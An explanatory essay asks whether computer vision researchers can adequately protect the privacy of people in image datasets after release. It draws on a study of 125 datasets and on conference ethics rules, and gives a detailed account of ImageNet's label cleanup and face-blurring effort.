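# Adding privacy protections after a dataset or product is released: is it good enough in computer vision research?

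## What does it mean to add privacy protection later, and what would count as adequate?

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images, such as where the pedestrians are in a street scene or what breed a dog is. Researchers mostly build these systems by training them on datasets, which are large collections of pictures with notes on what each one shows. Many of the pictures contain people, and researchers have often published the pictures first and dealt with those people's privacy later, if at all. The usual precedent is ImageNet, whose creators released it in 2009 and published a face-blurred version in 2021. Whether this approach is good enough depends on the type of protection and how long after release it is added.

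### Why the pictures are full of people

*Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) describes the making of a well-known dataset of 328,000 photographs. Workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, first marked which of 91 kinds of object appeared in each picture, then put a cross on each example, then traced its outline. Tracing alone took more than 22 hours of work per thousand objects, and there were 2.5 million objects. A model trains on the photographs and outlines until it can outline objects in new photographs.

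The COCO team wanted photographs of objects in everyday settings, and as a result the dataset included people. A web search for "dog" tends to return one large dog in the middle of the frame, while a search for "dog" and "car" together returns something closer to an ordinary street scene. So the team searched for pairs of objects on Flickr, where amateurs post their photographs. A later paper, *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018), counts 257,253 labelled people in COCO and 3,505,362 in its own, larger collection. Both figures count a person who appears in five photographs five times.

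Some of these people posed for the camera. Others are incidental persons, who appear in an image taken for another purpose. *BLINDSPOT* (2025), which proposes a way for passers-by to signal their wishes to a camera, defines a similar category, the "bystander", as anyone in view, other than the camera's user, who has not explicitly consented.

The legal term "data subject" covers both groups. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, a data subject is any living person whom the information identifies "directly or indirectly", according to the text published by the Luxembourg regulator CNPD. Someone whose face never shows is therefore still a data subject if her front door or the photograph's location data identify her. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that EU governments agreed in October 2026 to keep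 that definition in the planned revision of the law.

The data subject, the person shown in a picture, often doesn't know anyone who handles it. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, distinguish this person from the owner (usually the photographer, who holds the copyright), the uploader, and the host of the website. Permission from one does not imply permission from the others. Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*, found that some dataset makers took a Creative Commons licence, a standard public permission to reuse a work, to mean that the people in the photograph had consented. The licence covers the photographer's copyright but does not show that those people consented.

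### What release means

A team releases a dataset when it lets outsiders obtain it. In the most open case, anyone may download the pictures, copy them and train models on them, and nobody tracks who did. Some teams ask users to apply or accept terms first.

Very large datasets are often released as lists of web addresses. The makers of CommonPool, which Hong and colleagues audited, took image addresses from a web archive covering 2014 to 2022, downloaded 16.8 billion images, filtered them, and published a table of 12.8 billion addresses with captions. The table contains no images, so each user runs a script to fetch them from the original sites. By the time of the audit, users had downloaded CommonPool and its sister datasets 2.2 million times, including half a million times in a single month. The makers intended the data for academic research, but their licence for the table allows commercial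 use.

When a dataset is released as links instead of files, taking a photograph off the web also stops later users of the dataset from downloading it. This is a crude form of automatic removal, but earlier users keep their copies. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) tried the links in CommonPool's smallest version and could still download 9.8 million of 12.8 million images.

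### Four protections, three moments

Researchers can put off four different things.

The first standard is informed consent, which means permission that someone gives freely and in advance, knowing what she is agreeing to. The usual analysis goes back to the Belmont Report (1979), a US government commission's statement of principles that is still used by research ethics boards, the committees that approve research on people. It requires that the person has the relevant information, understands it and is not pressured. Obfuscation means hiding part of an image, usually a face, by blurring it, covering it or breaking it into coarse blocks. This can be done without informing the person or asking her permission. It can also leave private information visible. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) points out that a photograph of someone's kitchen may reveal private facts about the home even when every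 face is blurred.

Access limits restrict who gets the pictures and what they can use them for. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) reviews 14 datasets of people, 11 of them already withdrawn. It recommends that creators of sensitive datasets judge access requests case by case, because they cannot enforce written terms once a third party holds the files. Removal on request, the last of the four, works only for people who know their pictures are in the dataset. Andrews and colleagues call the opt-out in FFHQ, a set of faces taken from the web, "hollow" for this reason.

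A team can take any of these measures at collection, between collection and release, or after release, and only those taken after release count as deferred protection. *VB* (2026), a set of smartphone photographs from a New York campus, is an example of protection at collection. Anyone who took part knew about the photography, and bystanders' faces are absent, turned away or too small to identify. *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (2025) is an example of protection between collection and release. The team photographed public places in Montreal, blurred faces and licence plates with software, and checked the results by hand before using the pictures.

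Some cases are borderline because the team considered privacy before release but unprotected images still went out. CommonPool was released with face blurring, but the blurring happens on the user's computer, and the user can switch it off. The dataset's table also lists the location of each detected face. An opt-out form that a team publishes with its dataset is similar, since it protects nobody until somebody fills it in.

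### One photograph

Suppose a graduate student is photographing parked cars to train a system that recognises vehicles. One photo also shows a woman leaving a clinic with a legible sign, and the phone saves the time and place in the image file.

Before she takes the picture, the student has every option, and each takes little effort. She can wait ten seconds, cross the road and shoot from the other side, or walk over, explain the project and ask. If the woman says no, the student doesn't take the picture.

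A month later, the picture is on the lab's server with 50,000 others. Asking the woman for permission is now hard because nobody recorded who she was. The lab can still blur her face and the clinic sign, remove the time and place, or drop the picture. If the blurring software misses her, someone can catch the mistake in a second pass, because only the lab has the file. She has lost her chance to decide but has not yet been exposed to any stranger.

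Now suppose the lab releases the dataset as it is, and 400 groups download it. One group trains a model on it, and another merges it into a bigger collection. After someone else in the pictures complains, the lab blurs all the faces and releases a corrected version. The 401st group gets a picture of a car and a woman with a blurred face, which does protect her from that group. But the first 400 still have the picture of her leaving a clinic on a known morning, and the lab can only write to the groups whose addresses it has. The corrected version may not hide much from them either, because if the file names are unchanged, anyone with the old set can look up the face behind the blur.

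Blurring takes the same software and effort at the second and third moments, but the number of copies beyond the lab's reach only increases over time.

When researchers scrape a dataset from the web, the first moment is harder to use because the curator never meets the woman, and finding her might itself require face recognition. *How to DP-fy Your Data* notes that linking every person to every image they appear in may be practically impossible, and that attempting it raises privacy problems of its own. The curator can still choose different sources, or filter and blur images before publishing the dataset.

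### Four tests of adequacy

A late privacy protection can be well worth adding and still be inadequate, as the example of the 401st download shows. The following four tests are a way to judge adequacy, though no law or ethics code sets them out in this form.

One test of a later privacy measure is whether it reaches every person and every copy. A blurring tool may miss faces in the official version, and even perfect blurring there leaves earlier downloads unchanged. Copies also get reused in other datasets. *How Private is Private?* (2026), a benchmark of methods for disguising faces, draws partly on a derivative of MS-Celeb-1M, a celebrity face collection that its creators had taken down by 2020. The benchmark's own release is careful, with scripts and file lists instead of pictures, gated terms and removal on request, but the benchmark still uses faces from the withdrawn collection.

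*Does it undo exposure that has already happened?* Andrews and colleagues, who recommend several measures that a curator could also apply retroactively, warn that these "cannot undo incurred harm". But exposure doesn't always cause harm, and perhaps none of the 400 groups ever looks at the woman behind the hatchback. An answer must cover what the picture shows, how many people had it and for how long, so it will be different for a face in the crowd at a football match than for a patient at a clinic door.

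*Does it respect a choice that people should have had?* The Belmont Report asks that people have "the opportunity to choose what shall or shall not happen to them". The question covers only choices people should have had, because nobody thinks that every glance needs permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the example of a doctor who studies a mole on a patient's cheek from across the desk without asking, which might not breach informed consent. Someone could argue that a photograph taken on a public street is similar. But Hong and colleagues cite legal scholarship on "practical obscurity", the protection people get from being scattered and hard to find. A passer-by who accepts being seen on the street doesn't thereby accept a permanent, searchable place in a collection that thousands of strangers hold. That reply seems right for large public datasets,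 but weaker for a few hundred pictures that stay inside one lab.

*Was waiting necessary?* Under the Belmont Report, researchers should limit risks to those necessary for the research and consider whether they need human subjects at all. Sometimes they don't. *PASS* (2021) started with an existing pool of photographs, removed those with people in them, and produced about 1.4 million images as a substitute for ImageNet in pretraining, the general first stage of training a model. A system for detecting pedestrians, however, needs images of people.

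Asking for consent first can also spoil the data. One dataset contains photographs of college students taken from a distance, and its creators considered it an advantage that the students did not know and so did not pose. Even if they were right, that is a reason to wait until after taking the photographs to ask, not until after releasing them. The Belmont Report allows incomplete disclosure only under strict conditions, including an adequate plan, where appropriate, for telling people afterwards. It also distinguishes cases where disclosure would ruin the research from those where it would only inconvenience the investigator.

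Cost is the other usual reason for waiting, and it depends heavily on scale. Andrews and colleagues cite GeoDE, a set of 62,000 photographs of objects with no personally identifying information, which its makers commissioned from contributors for $1.08 each. At that price, a dataset the size of COCO would cost about $354,000, which is a lot for a university lab but little for a large company, and one the size of CommonPool would cost nearly $14 billion.

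People who agree on all four answers may still disagree about whether the protection is adequate. Someone who judges by total benefit will care most about how many people the measure reaches and how much exposure remains, and will weigh these against what the dataset made possible. They will care that people weren't given a choice because asking people tends to protect them. If nobody was harmed and the research was valuable, they may consider late blurring adequate. Someone who believes people have a right to be asked will treat the third test as close to decisive. On that view, the lab wronged the woman outside the clinic when it published her picture, whether or not anyone ever recognised her, and blurring it later does not undo that wrong.

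The Belmont Report takes a position between the two. It allows benefits to others to justify some risk to the subject if the subject's rights have been protected, and it gives special weight to the subject's own risks. Under that rule, a large enough benefit can justify a remaining risk, but it cannot replace permission that the researchers were obliged to seek and didn't.

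## How common is it in computer vision research?

Computer vision researchers routinely publish pictures of people without asking them, at least when the pictures come from the web or the street, and they seldom add privacy protections later. The fullest evidence on both points is in *From Human to Data to Dataset* (Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues, 2023), a study of the documentation of 125 datasets.

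### The study of 125 datasets

The team began with a list of 2,227 image and video datasets. They took 753 from an earlier study of computer vision conferences, and most of the rest from PapersWithCode, an online catalogue of machine learning papers and data.

They then picked 125 datasets: the ten most cited, 22 from the earlier study, five that people can search on exposing.ai (a website for finding one's own Flickr photographs in datasets), and 88 chosen at random. Every dataset had to show people and use public data, meaning material from websites, public places, public records or earlier public datasets. For each one, a team member read the original paper and the dataset's website, and opened the data itself if questions remained.

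| What the team found | Datasets (of 125) |
| --- | --- |
| Includes ordinary people, not only celebrities or public figures | 101 |
| Documentation mentions consent from anyone | 2 |
| Documentation mentions consent from the people shown | 1 |
| Makers offer to remove pictures on request | 3 |
| Makers offer this to the people shown, not only to copyright owners | 1 |
| Anyone can download all of it without an agreement | 75 |
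| Users must accept an agreement for some or all of it | 36 |
| No longer available | 14 |

Even the two datasets with some consent are weak examples. The FACEBOOK100 team got permission from 50 people, but it is unclear whether their friends, who are also in the data, agreed. The Flickr1024 team asked the copyright holders, who may not be the people in the pictures. A few teams explained why they hadn't asked for consent. One had taken photographs from Hot-or-Not, a site where visitors rated strangers' looks, and argued that anyone who posted there had waived their privacy.

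The three offers of removal all come with datasets of famous people's faces. Two are addressed to copyright owners, and only Celeb-DF invites the people shown to write in. The datasets of ordinary people came with no such offer, although ordinary people probably have more reason to expect privacy. Apart from the two teams that sought consent, no team mentions telling people that their pictures had been collected, so few people would know to ask for removal.

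Terms of use rarely protected the people in the datasets either. Of the datasets the team could still find online, 62 had restrictions on use, usually to secure credit for the makers, bar commercial use or protect the makers from liability. Only three had terms against violating the privacy or dignity of the people shown. One of the three contained pictures of transgender people before and after transition, which its makers had taken from YouTube videos without explicit consent.

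Creators later withdrew five of the datasets. MegaFace closed because its makers no longer wanted to pay for and maintain the servers, though the press had criticised it the year before. Tiny Images was withdrawn over offensive pictures and labels. The other three were withdrawn after public criticism of how the pictures had been obtained or how others were using them. So in this sample, deferred protection mostly meant taking the whole dataset down under pressure.

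### What the count can and cannot show

The figures cover only datasets built from public data. Scheuerman and colleagues left out datasets whose makers recruited volunteers or hired people to pose, where consent is most likely. The sample also leans towards famous and controversial datasets, because the team did not choose 37 of the datasets at random. This has little effect on the consent figure, since even if both of the datasets that mention consent were among the 88 chosen at random, the share there would be only 2.3%.

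A more serious limit is that Scheuerman and colleagues relied on published material, and what dataset makers wrote may differ from what they did. A lab could have asked everyone and never mentioned it. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, call this kind of gap "documentation debt". They compiled descriptions of 226 datasets that researchers use to study whether algorithms treat groups fairly, and found that information was sometimes missing and sometimes existed where few users would see it. They contacted the datasets' creators and other experts to fill the gaps, and 79 people responded.

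A lab that filmed 50 students in a courtyard may have obtained their consent without reporting it in the paper. But 98 of the 125 datasets drew on websites, and a team that scraped 100,000 faces would have had to identify and write to each person. It is hard to believe that anyone did this and then left it out of the paper. The count is therefore probably close to the truth for web data and less reliable for the ten datasets that drew on public spaces.

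The study doesn't report how many datasets had blurred faces. But only one of the 125, which was filmed from drones, had no recognisable human faces, so few teams can have blurred thoroughly. Practice may have changed since the study, whose citation counts date from January 2022, before CommonPool came out with face blurring on by default.

### What researchers say they believe

In 2020 the journal *Nature* surveyed 480 researchers who worked on facial recognition, computer vision and AI, two-thirds of them in Europe and North America. According to Biometric Update's *Ban public real-time face biometrics, 4 in 10 researchers say*, 193 of them (40%) said researchers should get specific informed consent from people before using their faces in facial recognition research. Others thought following the image's licence was enough. Just under half said such research should require approval from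 an ethics board, and about a quarter said it depends on the project.

Of the survey respondents, 40% thought consent necessary, but the makers of only 1.6% of the 125 datasets mention it. These numbers don't measure the same thing. The survey question concerned facial recognition, while the datasets serve many purposes, including shadow detection and scene understanding. People who answer an ethics survey may also care more about ethics than people who ignore it, and many respondents will have used faces that somebody else collected. Still, the gap makes it hard to claim that researchers release data before adding protections because they have considered the practice and see nothing wrong with it.

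More recent evidence comes from *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2024), which is based on 45- to 60-minute interviews with 30 people who had built datasets of images, text or both. The interviews took place between November 2023 and March 2024. All 30 people had made at least one dataset with fairness in mind, so they were probably more careful than average.

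Even these interviewees felt pressure to build large datasets. One doubted that anyone would train on a fair dataset unless it was very large. Another saw technical reasons for large open datasets and ethical reasons against them. Several questioned indiscriminate scraping, but downloading data by hand can be very slow. One interviewee spent two years doing it because the source did not allow automated collection.

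Interviewees also considered open access part of what makes a dataset fair. This makes sense for a student at a poorly funded university, since restricted access favours researchers with connections, but people who appear in the data may want access restricted. A careful curator can therefore publish a dataset openly for ethical reasons, and well-meaning curators probably cause some of the exposure that later fixes try to limit.

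### What the conferences ask for

Computer vision researchers publish much of their work at conferences, so conference organisers have power over how researchers treat data. The largest is the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR). Its 2026 author guidelines cover any paper that uses personal data. If an ethics board approved the work, the authors need only say so. If not, they should explain how they got the data and whether the people in it consented, or why consent "perhaps, could not be obtained".

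That rule is meant for new data. The organisers encourage authors who use someone else's published dataset to check how its makers collected it, but don't require it. CVPR also tells reviewers not to mark a paper down for leaving the subject out, and describes the goal as raising awareness. Authors may use a popular dataset even if nobody knows whether it had ethics approval, though the organisers encourage them to discuss why no better alternative exists.

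The organisers are stricter about withdrawn datasets. They say authors should generally not use them and must justify in detail any use they feel is unavoidable. CVPR's 2025 guidance allowed reviewers to demand a comparison on a withdrawn dataset after consulting the conference's officers. The 2026 guidance removed that exception, so reviewers can no longer demand one.

Other vision conferences have similar ethics guidelines. CVPR 2026 adapted its guidelines from the 2025 guidelines of CVPR and the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV). WACV, a more applied conference, also adapted its 2027 guidelines from ICCV's. All of these include questions to consider, such as whether the people in the data consented. CVPR's questions also cover how people could get themselves removed from a dataset, which is a right under European law. But the organisers expect to reject papers on ethical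 grounds only in exceptional circumstances.

ECCV, the European conference, has stricter written rules. Its 2026 authors must also follow the code of its publisher, Springer Nature, under which a study of human participants should include a statement of ethics approval or exemption and a statement of informed consent. A paper that violates the code risks removal. Whether a study of scraped photographs should include these statements depends on whether ethics boards count the people in them as participants.

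NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference that also publishes vision datasets, has the plainest rule on consent. Under its Code of Ethics, anyone who creates a dataset of real people should ask for their explicit consent or explain why they could not. Datasets should also reveal as little identifying information as possible unless the people agreed to it. Authors may use a withdrawn dataset only to audit or criticise it.

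*Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) announced that each dataset submitted to the track must now come with a machine-readable file covering its limitations, biases, intended uses and social impact. One field is for personal or sensitive information. The list of fields NeurIPS publishes has none for consent, though a team could mention it under data collection. A submission can be rejected if the file is missing, but a dataset with unblurred faces meets the requirement if the team reports them in the right field.

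The rules make researchers write about protecting data, but mostly don't make them do it before release. Writing about it may still help, since a student who must explain in print why she did not ask for consent might decide to ask. Reviewers do seem to notice more. NeurIPS (2023) reported that reviewers flagged 91 main-track papers for privacy or security concerns that year, up from 63 in 2022, although those papers came from all of machine learning. But a team can satisfy most of these rules by explaining why it did not get consent, and CVPR, ICCV's successors and NeurIPS do not require anyone to blur faces. Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices*, noted that even after ethics reviews and checklists were introduced, it was uncertain whether researchers manage datasets consistently.

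### Rules that favour early and open release

Some other conference rules have the opposite effect. CVPR authors who want credit for a dataset must have it ready by the deadline for the final version of the paper. Otherwise, the paper is judged on its other merits. Under the 2025 guidance, authors could require users to log in or request permission, as long as they didn't unreasonably refuse or delay other researchers. Authors still waiting for an ethics board's decision were supposed to hold off on submitting.

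NeurIPS is less tolerant of limits on access. Its FAQ (NeurIPS, 2026) calls gated access an "exceptional measure". A team may use it where the public good requires it, as with sensitive medical data, but only if the procedure is quick, open to a large section of the public and guaranteed to last for years. Misusing it can get a paper rejected without review. The organisers reasonably want other researchers to be able to check and reuse the data, but a lab that judged each request individually, as *An Ethical Highlighter* recommends for sensitive data, would struggle to meet these conditions.

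Datasets submitted to NeurIPS can also become public before any reviewer has had a chance to raise a privacy concern. The 2026 call for papers set 6 May as the deadline for submissions, including the data, and 24 September as the date for decisions. Two of the four hosting platforms that the organisers recommend let teams share a dataset with reviewers through a private link during those months. The other two, Hugging Face and OpenML, require the dataset to be public at submission, so a team that uses either one publishes its pictures more than four months before learning whether the paper is accepted.

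### Why releasing first pays

Suppose two labs photograph street scenes over the same summer. One submits its dataset in November with every face visible. The other spends the autumn blurring faces, checking the results by hand and replacing pictures that show too much, and submits six months later. Reviewers who weigh novelty will ask what the second dataset adds to the first. By then other groups may have published results on the first dataset, and researchers who want to compare their methods with those results have to use the same pictures.

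The rewards for becoming the standard dataset can be very large. Fabris and colleagues traced which datasets appeared in 558 papers on algorithmic fairness. Nine datasets each appeared in ten or more papers, while over 100 of the 226 appeared only once. The most popular, a set of US census records from 1994, appeared in 118. Most of these are not vision papers, but Fabris and colleagues note that studies of computer vision found a similar pattern. As an example of how much teams care about being early, they cite a face dataset whose makers presented it as the second with race labels, when at least four others were already available.

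Researchers get much less credit for maintaining a dataset than for releasing one. Zhao and colleagues' interviewees described broken links, having to find replacement images, and having no way to know who is using their data. They can't tell from citations, since a paper may cite a dataset without using it. Storage is now a smaller problem, because Hugging Face will host 300 gigabytes per public dataset. But people still have to answer removal requests, recheck the blurring, and write to users. By then, the doctoral student who built the dataset has often graduated, and a project grant may have ended. An earlier version of the NeurIPS hosting guidelines included a maintenance plan among the fields for authors to fill in, but the final minimum list omits it.

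A team can get a second paper from repairing its first dataset, because the NeurIPS track accepts audits of existing datasets and work on better curation. This is better than no reward for repair, but it also means that a lab that adds protections after release might publish one more paper than a lab that did the same work before release.

Some incentives run the other way. Bad publicity has ended several datasets, and since conferences now discourage the use of withdrawn data, a withdrawn dataset loses much of its future value to the field. But this risk is more distant and less certain than a November deadline, and the makers of most of the 125 datasets never faced it.

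### Usual and right

Releasing public data without consent is clearly common. That could be some evidence that it's acceptable if the researchers who do it had considered and approved of it, and if the people pictured had some say. The *Nature* survey is evidence against the first condition. On the second, Scheuerman and colleagues cite a survey of Twitter users in which about two-thirds didn't know that researchers might use their tweets, and almost half thought researchers weren't allowed to. Photographs usually reveal more than tweets. But people often object to particular uses rather than to research in general, so many might have agreed if asked. The practice isn't evidence either way, because it developed without asking them.

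Whether a practice was common affects how much blame a researcher deserves, but not how exposed the people in the pictures are. A student who scraped Flickr for faces in 2012 was doing what supervisors and the most cited papers treated as normal, so it seems harsh to judge him like someone who broke a clear rule. Someone who does the same in 2026 has had to read a conference's rules on consent and answer them in writing, and has much less of an excuse.

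## What happened with ImageNet?

Unlike the makers of most of those 125 datasets, the ImageNet team went back years after release and changed the data, partly to protect the people in it, so anyone defending publishing first will point to ImageNet. Whether that defence holds depends on how much the team fixed and whether they could have done the same work before release.

### Building the dataset

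The team wanted to illustrate most English nouns. They took the nouns from WordNet, a database that Princeton psychologists and linguists began in 1985. It groups synonyms and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that a greyhound is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of mammal. Software then searched for each noun in several languages on several image search engines and downloaded the results.

Search engines at the time mostly matched captions, and only about one picture in ten showed what was searched for. According to *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), the ImageNet team had more than 50,000 Mechanical Turk workers sort through over 160 million candidate pictures. Workers saw a target such as "Burmese cat" and clicked on every picture that contained one, even if it also showed a person. Luccioni and Crawford (2024) note in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* that the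 team never gathered consent from the people pictured.

People usually date ImageNet's release to 2009, but the collection announced in that year's paper was only about a tenth complete, with 3.2 million pictures. According to Luccioni and Crawford, the team released a first official version of 9 million pictures in 2010 and the full 14.2 million in autumn 2011.

From 2010 to 2017 the team also ran a yearly challenge on a subset of 1,000 categories, in which programs had five guesses to name the object in each picture. In 2011 the leading programs got about 25% of the pictures wrong. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, got 16% wrong, and much of computer vision switched to neural networks. The challenge subset is still what most people mean by "ImageNet". Only three of its categories are people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), while the full dataset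 had 2,832.

### The labels, 2018 to 2021

The first widely publicized criticism was about those 2,832 categories. *Excavating AI* (Crawford and Paglen, 2019) showed that a picture of a young man drinking beer was labelled "alcoholic", and one of a woman smiling in a bikini with several insulting words for a promiscuous woman. Crawford and Paglen also built ImageNet Roulette, a website that found the face in an uploaded photograph and returned the nearest person label. Axios reported in *The world through AI's eye* (2019) that some users got "woman" and many got racist labels.

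The team published its own findings on 17 September 2019, while Roulette was in the news. It had started work a year earlier and had stopped offering the full dataset for download in January 2019. Twelve graduate students had marked 1,593 of the person categories as unsafe. According to The Art Newspaper (2019), 438 of these were offensive in any context and 1,155 in some contexts. Paid workers then rated how easily each remaining word brings a picture to mind, because some categories, such as philanthropist, can't be seen in a photograph. Only 158 categories passed both checks.

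The cleaned dataset came out in March 2021. ImageNet (2021) reported removing 2,702 categories, but Luccioni and Crawford counted 2,674 when they compared the two versions. Removing the categories also removed about a million pictures.

This repair addressed the labels. Yang, Qinami and colleagues put the privacy of the people in the pictures outside the scope of their work, so they removed a person's picture only if it had an objectionable label. Luccioni and Crawford found 25,593 pictures from the deleted categories still in the new version under other labels, and thousands of pictures of identifiable people, including children. Crawford had been one of the original critics, but anyone with the data can check these counts.

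### The audit of 2020

In *Large Datasets* (2020), Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane ran face-analysis programs on the challenge subset, which the label repair had not touched. One program found 101,070 people in 83,436 pictures. Another, which covered only the training pictures, found 132,201 people.

The researchers then used software that scores pictures for sexual content to pick out five categories, all swimwear, underwear or miniskirts, and labelled the suspect pictures by hand. They confirmed 62 as misogynistic, including photographs taken up women's skirts, voyeuristic beach photographs and pictures of exposed private parts.

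Prabhu and Birhane could also easily link people in the dataset, most of them women, to their real identities. They used reverse image search tools, which look for other pictures of the same face on the web and which anyone could use for a small fee. Some of the people were teachers, doctors or professors. Prabhu and Birhane withheld the numbers and the locations of the pictures to avoid drawing attention to the victims, so we can't say how often re-identification would succeed.

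"Large Image Datasets: A Pyrrhic Win for Computer Vision?" proposed deleting the worst pictures, replacing them with pictures of people who had agreed and been paid, blurring faces, and requiring ethics board review for large datasets. The paper also audited 80 Million Tiny Images, which MIT withdrew within weeks. The ImageNet team kept its dataset and repaired it.

### Finding 562,626 faces

The team released the face-blurred version of the challenge subset on 11 March 2021. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2022) describes how they made it and how much it reduced model accuracy.

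The ImageNet team began by running Amazon's commercial face detector, Rekognition, over all 1,431,093 pictures, which took less than a day and cost at most $1,500. Workers on Mechanical Turk then corrected the detector's boxes so that each covered the mouth, nose, eyes, forehead and cheeks. They also drew boxes around nudity and other unsuitable content. Each task had 50 pictures, including three with errors the team had added deliberately. A worker who failed to fix two of these had to start again.

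The result was 562,626 faces in 243,198 pictures, or 17% of the total. That is almost three times as many pictures as the main program in Prabhu and Birhane's audit had found, so the audit had understated the exposure. The audit left out the 100,000 test pictures, but these can account for only a small part of the difference. Faces appear in 97.5% of the bridegroom pictures and 0.1% of the pictures of the rock beauty, a fish. In 106 of the 1,000 categories, more than half the pictures have faces.

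To check the boxes, two graduate students went through 1,000 pictures from 20 categories in which they expected the detector to do badly. Ten were categories of mammals, whose faces the detector sometimes mistook for human ones, and the other ten were the categories with the most people. The detector missed 43 faces, all in the crowded categories, and the workers reduced the number missed to 19. The rate of missed faces over the whole subset should be much lower, but some faces will have stayed visible.

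### The blurring formula

The team blurred the faces in four steps:

1. Enlarge each face box on every side by a tenth of its diagonal.
2. Make a mask, which is a second picture of the same size with the value 1 inside the boxes and 0 outside.
3. Blur both the photograph and the mask with a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The blur radius is a tenth of the largest diagonal of any face box in the picture.
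4. Mix the original and the blurred photograph, pixel by pixel:

new = m × blurred + (1 − m) × original

Here m is the value of the blurred mask at that pixel. Deep inside a large box, m is close to 1 and the blurred photograph replaces the original. Far from any face, m is 0 and the original is unchanged. Near the edges of the box, m falls gradually, which avoids a visible border.

The formula can leave small background faces mostly visible when the image also contains a much larger face. Suppose one face has a box with a diagonal of 300 pixels, and a passer-by further back has a box of 30 by 40 pixels. The blur radius is then 30 pixels, so blurring the mask nearly erases the passer-by's box. If the radius is the standard deviation of the blur, as it is in common image software, m is only about 0.3 at the centre of the passer-by's face, and about 70% of the original shows through. These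 figures are calculated from the formula, not measured, but the people affected are the incidental ones the team wanted to protect. The team's alternative method, covering each face with a flat grey box, doesn't have this problem.

### What blurring cost

To measure the effect on accuracy, Yang, Yau and colleagues trained 15 neural networks, from AlexNet to more recent designs, separately on the original, blurred and covered pictures. They tested each network on the same kind of pictures it had trained on. They used the same settings for all three versions and trained every network three times from different random starts, to separate the effect of blurring from chance.

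Blurring faces lowered five-guess accuracy by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points, depending on the network, and covering them lowered it by 0.3 to 1.0. When only the first guess counted, blurring lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.0 points and covering by 0.6 to 1.2. The researchers also trained networks on blurred pictures and tested them on originals, since a camera in a real product will see ordinary faces. The loss in five-guess accuracy was again small, averaging 0.67 points.

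Accuracy fell by more than the average in some categories. Five-guess accuracy fell by 8.9 points for harmonicas and 8.7 points for masks, both of which sit on or against the face. First-guess accuracy fell by 12.8 points for "Eskimo dog" but rose by 16.9 for the nearly identical "Siberian husky", because the networks had only changed which of the two labels they predicted more often.

Researchers also pretrain networks on ImageNet, then train them briefly on a smaller dataset for another task. The team tried four such tasks. The table gives scores averaged over the networks they tested. The first four rows show accuracy, and the last two show mean average precision, a related score out of 100.

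| Task | Original | Blurred | Covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, first guess | 70.0 | 69.4 | 69.1 |
| ImageNet, five guesses | 89.1 | 88.6 | 88.4 |
| Recognising objects (CIFAR-10) | 94.8 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| Recognising scenes (SUN) | 52.6 | 52.5 | 52.1 |
| Locating objects (PASCAL VOC) | 79.4 | 79.3 | 79.4 |
| Describing faces (CelebA) | 53.1 | 53.6 | 53.8 |

Pretraining on blurred faces did practically no harm on the first three of these tasks. Locating people, one of the PASCAL VOC categories, didn't suffer either. The face task, which asks whether someone is smiling or wearing glasses, is weaker evidence. With blurred pretraining, AlexNet's score fell from 55.5 to 50.7, while another network, ResNet50, rose from 42.8 to 50.9. With swings that large in both directions, a real loss of a point or two could easily go unnoticed.

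Yang, Yau and colleagues write that blurring faces gives no formal guarantee of privacy, because people and machines may still recognise someone by height or clothing. Their main worry is that blurring could give a false impression of such a guarantee. They call hiding faces a first step, since addresses, names and other private details stay visible.

### The dispute over credit

When the face paper first appeared, in March 2021, it didn't cite Prabhu and Birhane, who had recommended blurring the year before. In AI Business's *Researchers blur faces in seminal ImageNet dataset; object recognition algorithms maintain accuracy*, Birhane called this part of a "pattern of erasure" of Black women's work. According to VentureBeat's *ImageNet creators find blurring faces for privacy has a minimal impact*, she and Prabhu said they had tried several times to reach the team, and that Prabhu had presented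 the ideas at a 2020 event that included Fei-Fei Li, one of ImageNet's founders. Olga Russakovsky, another member of the team, promised a citation, and the 2022 version has one.

The team probably didn't get the idea of blurring faces from the audit. In a note dated 13 October 2019, more than eight months before the audit came out, Yang, Qinami and colleagues listed blurring among their current work and hoped to release a first set of updates by the end of that year. The critics still had a fair complaint, because researchers should cite earlier published work on the same problem wherever their own idea came from. The note also helps in judging how much outside pressure caused the repair, since the team began work on the labels before Roulette made news but first mentioned blurring a month after it.

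### What the website offers now

In March 2021 the ImageNet team told VentureBeat that they planned to replace the unblurred version with the blurred one. They don't seem to have done so. In 2024 Luccioni and Crawford found the blurred version on the website alongside the earlier ones. In August 2026 ImageNet's public download page offered the challenge subset, with 1,281,167 training pictures, through Kaggle, a data science website, and did not mention a blurred version. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* lists the same number of training pictures.

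The blurred training set has 101 fewer pictures than the original, according to the *Dataset Card for Face-Obfuscated-Imagenet*, which describes a repackaged copy. Judging by their number, the files on offer are therefore almost certainly the unblurred ones. Users who request only the blurred pictures from the repackaged copy also download the originals, because the software fetches every version at once.

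To get the full dataset, researchers must request access and accept seven terms. The terms limit use to non-commercial research and education, and require researchers to defend the ImageNet team and its universities against legal claims arising from their use. None of the terms mentions the people in the pictures or forbids trying to identify them.

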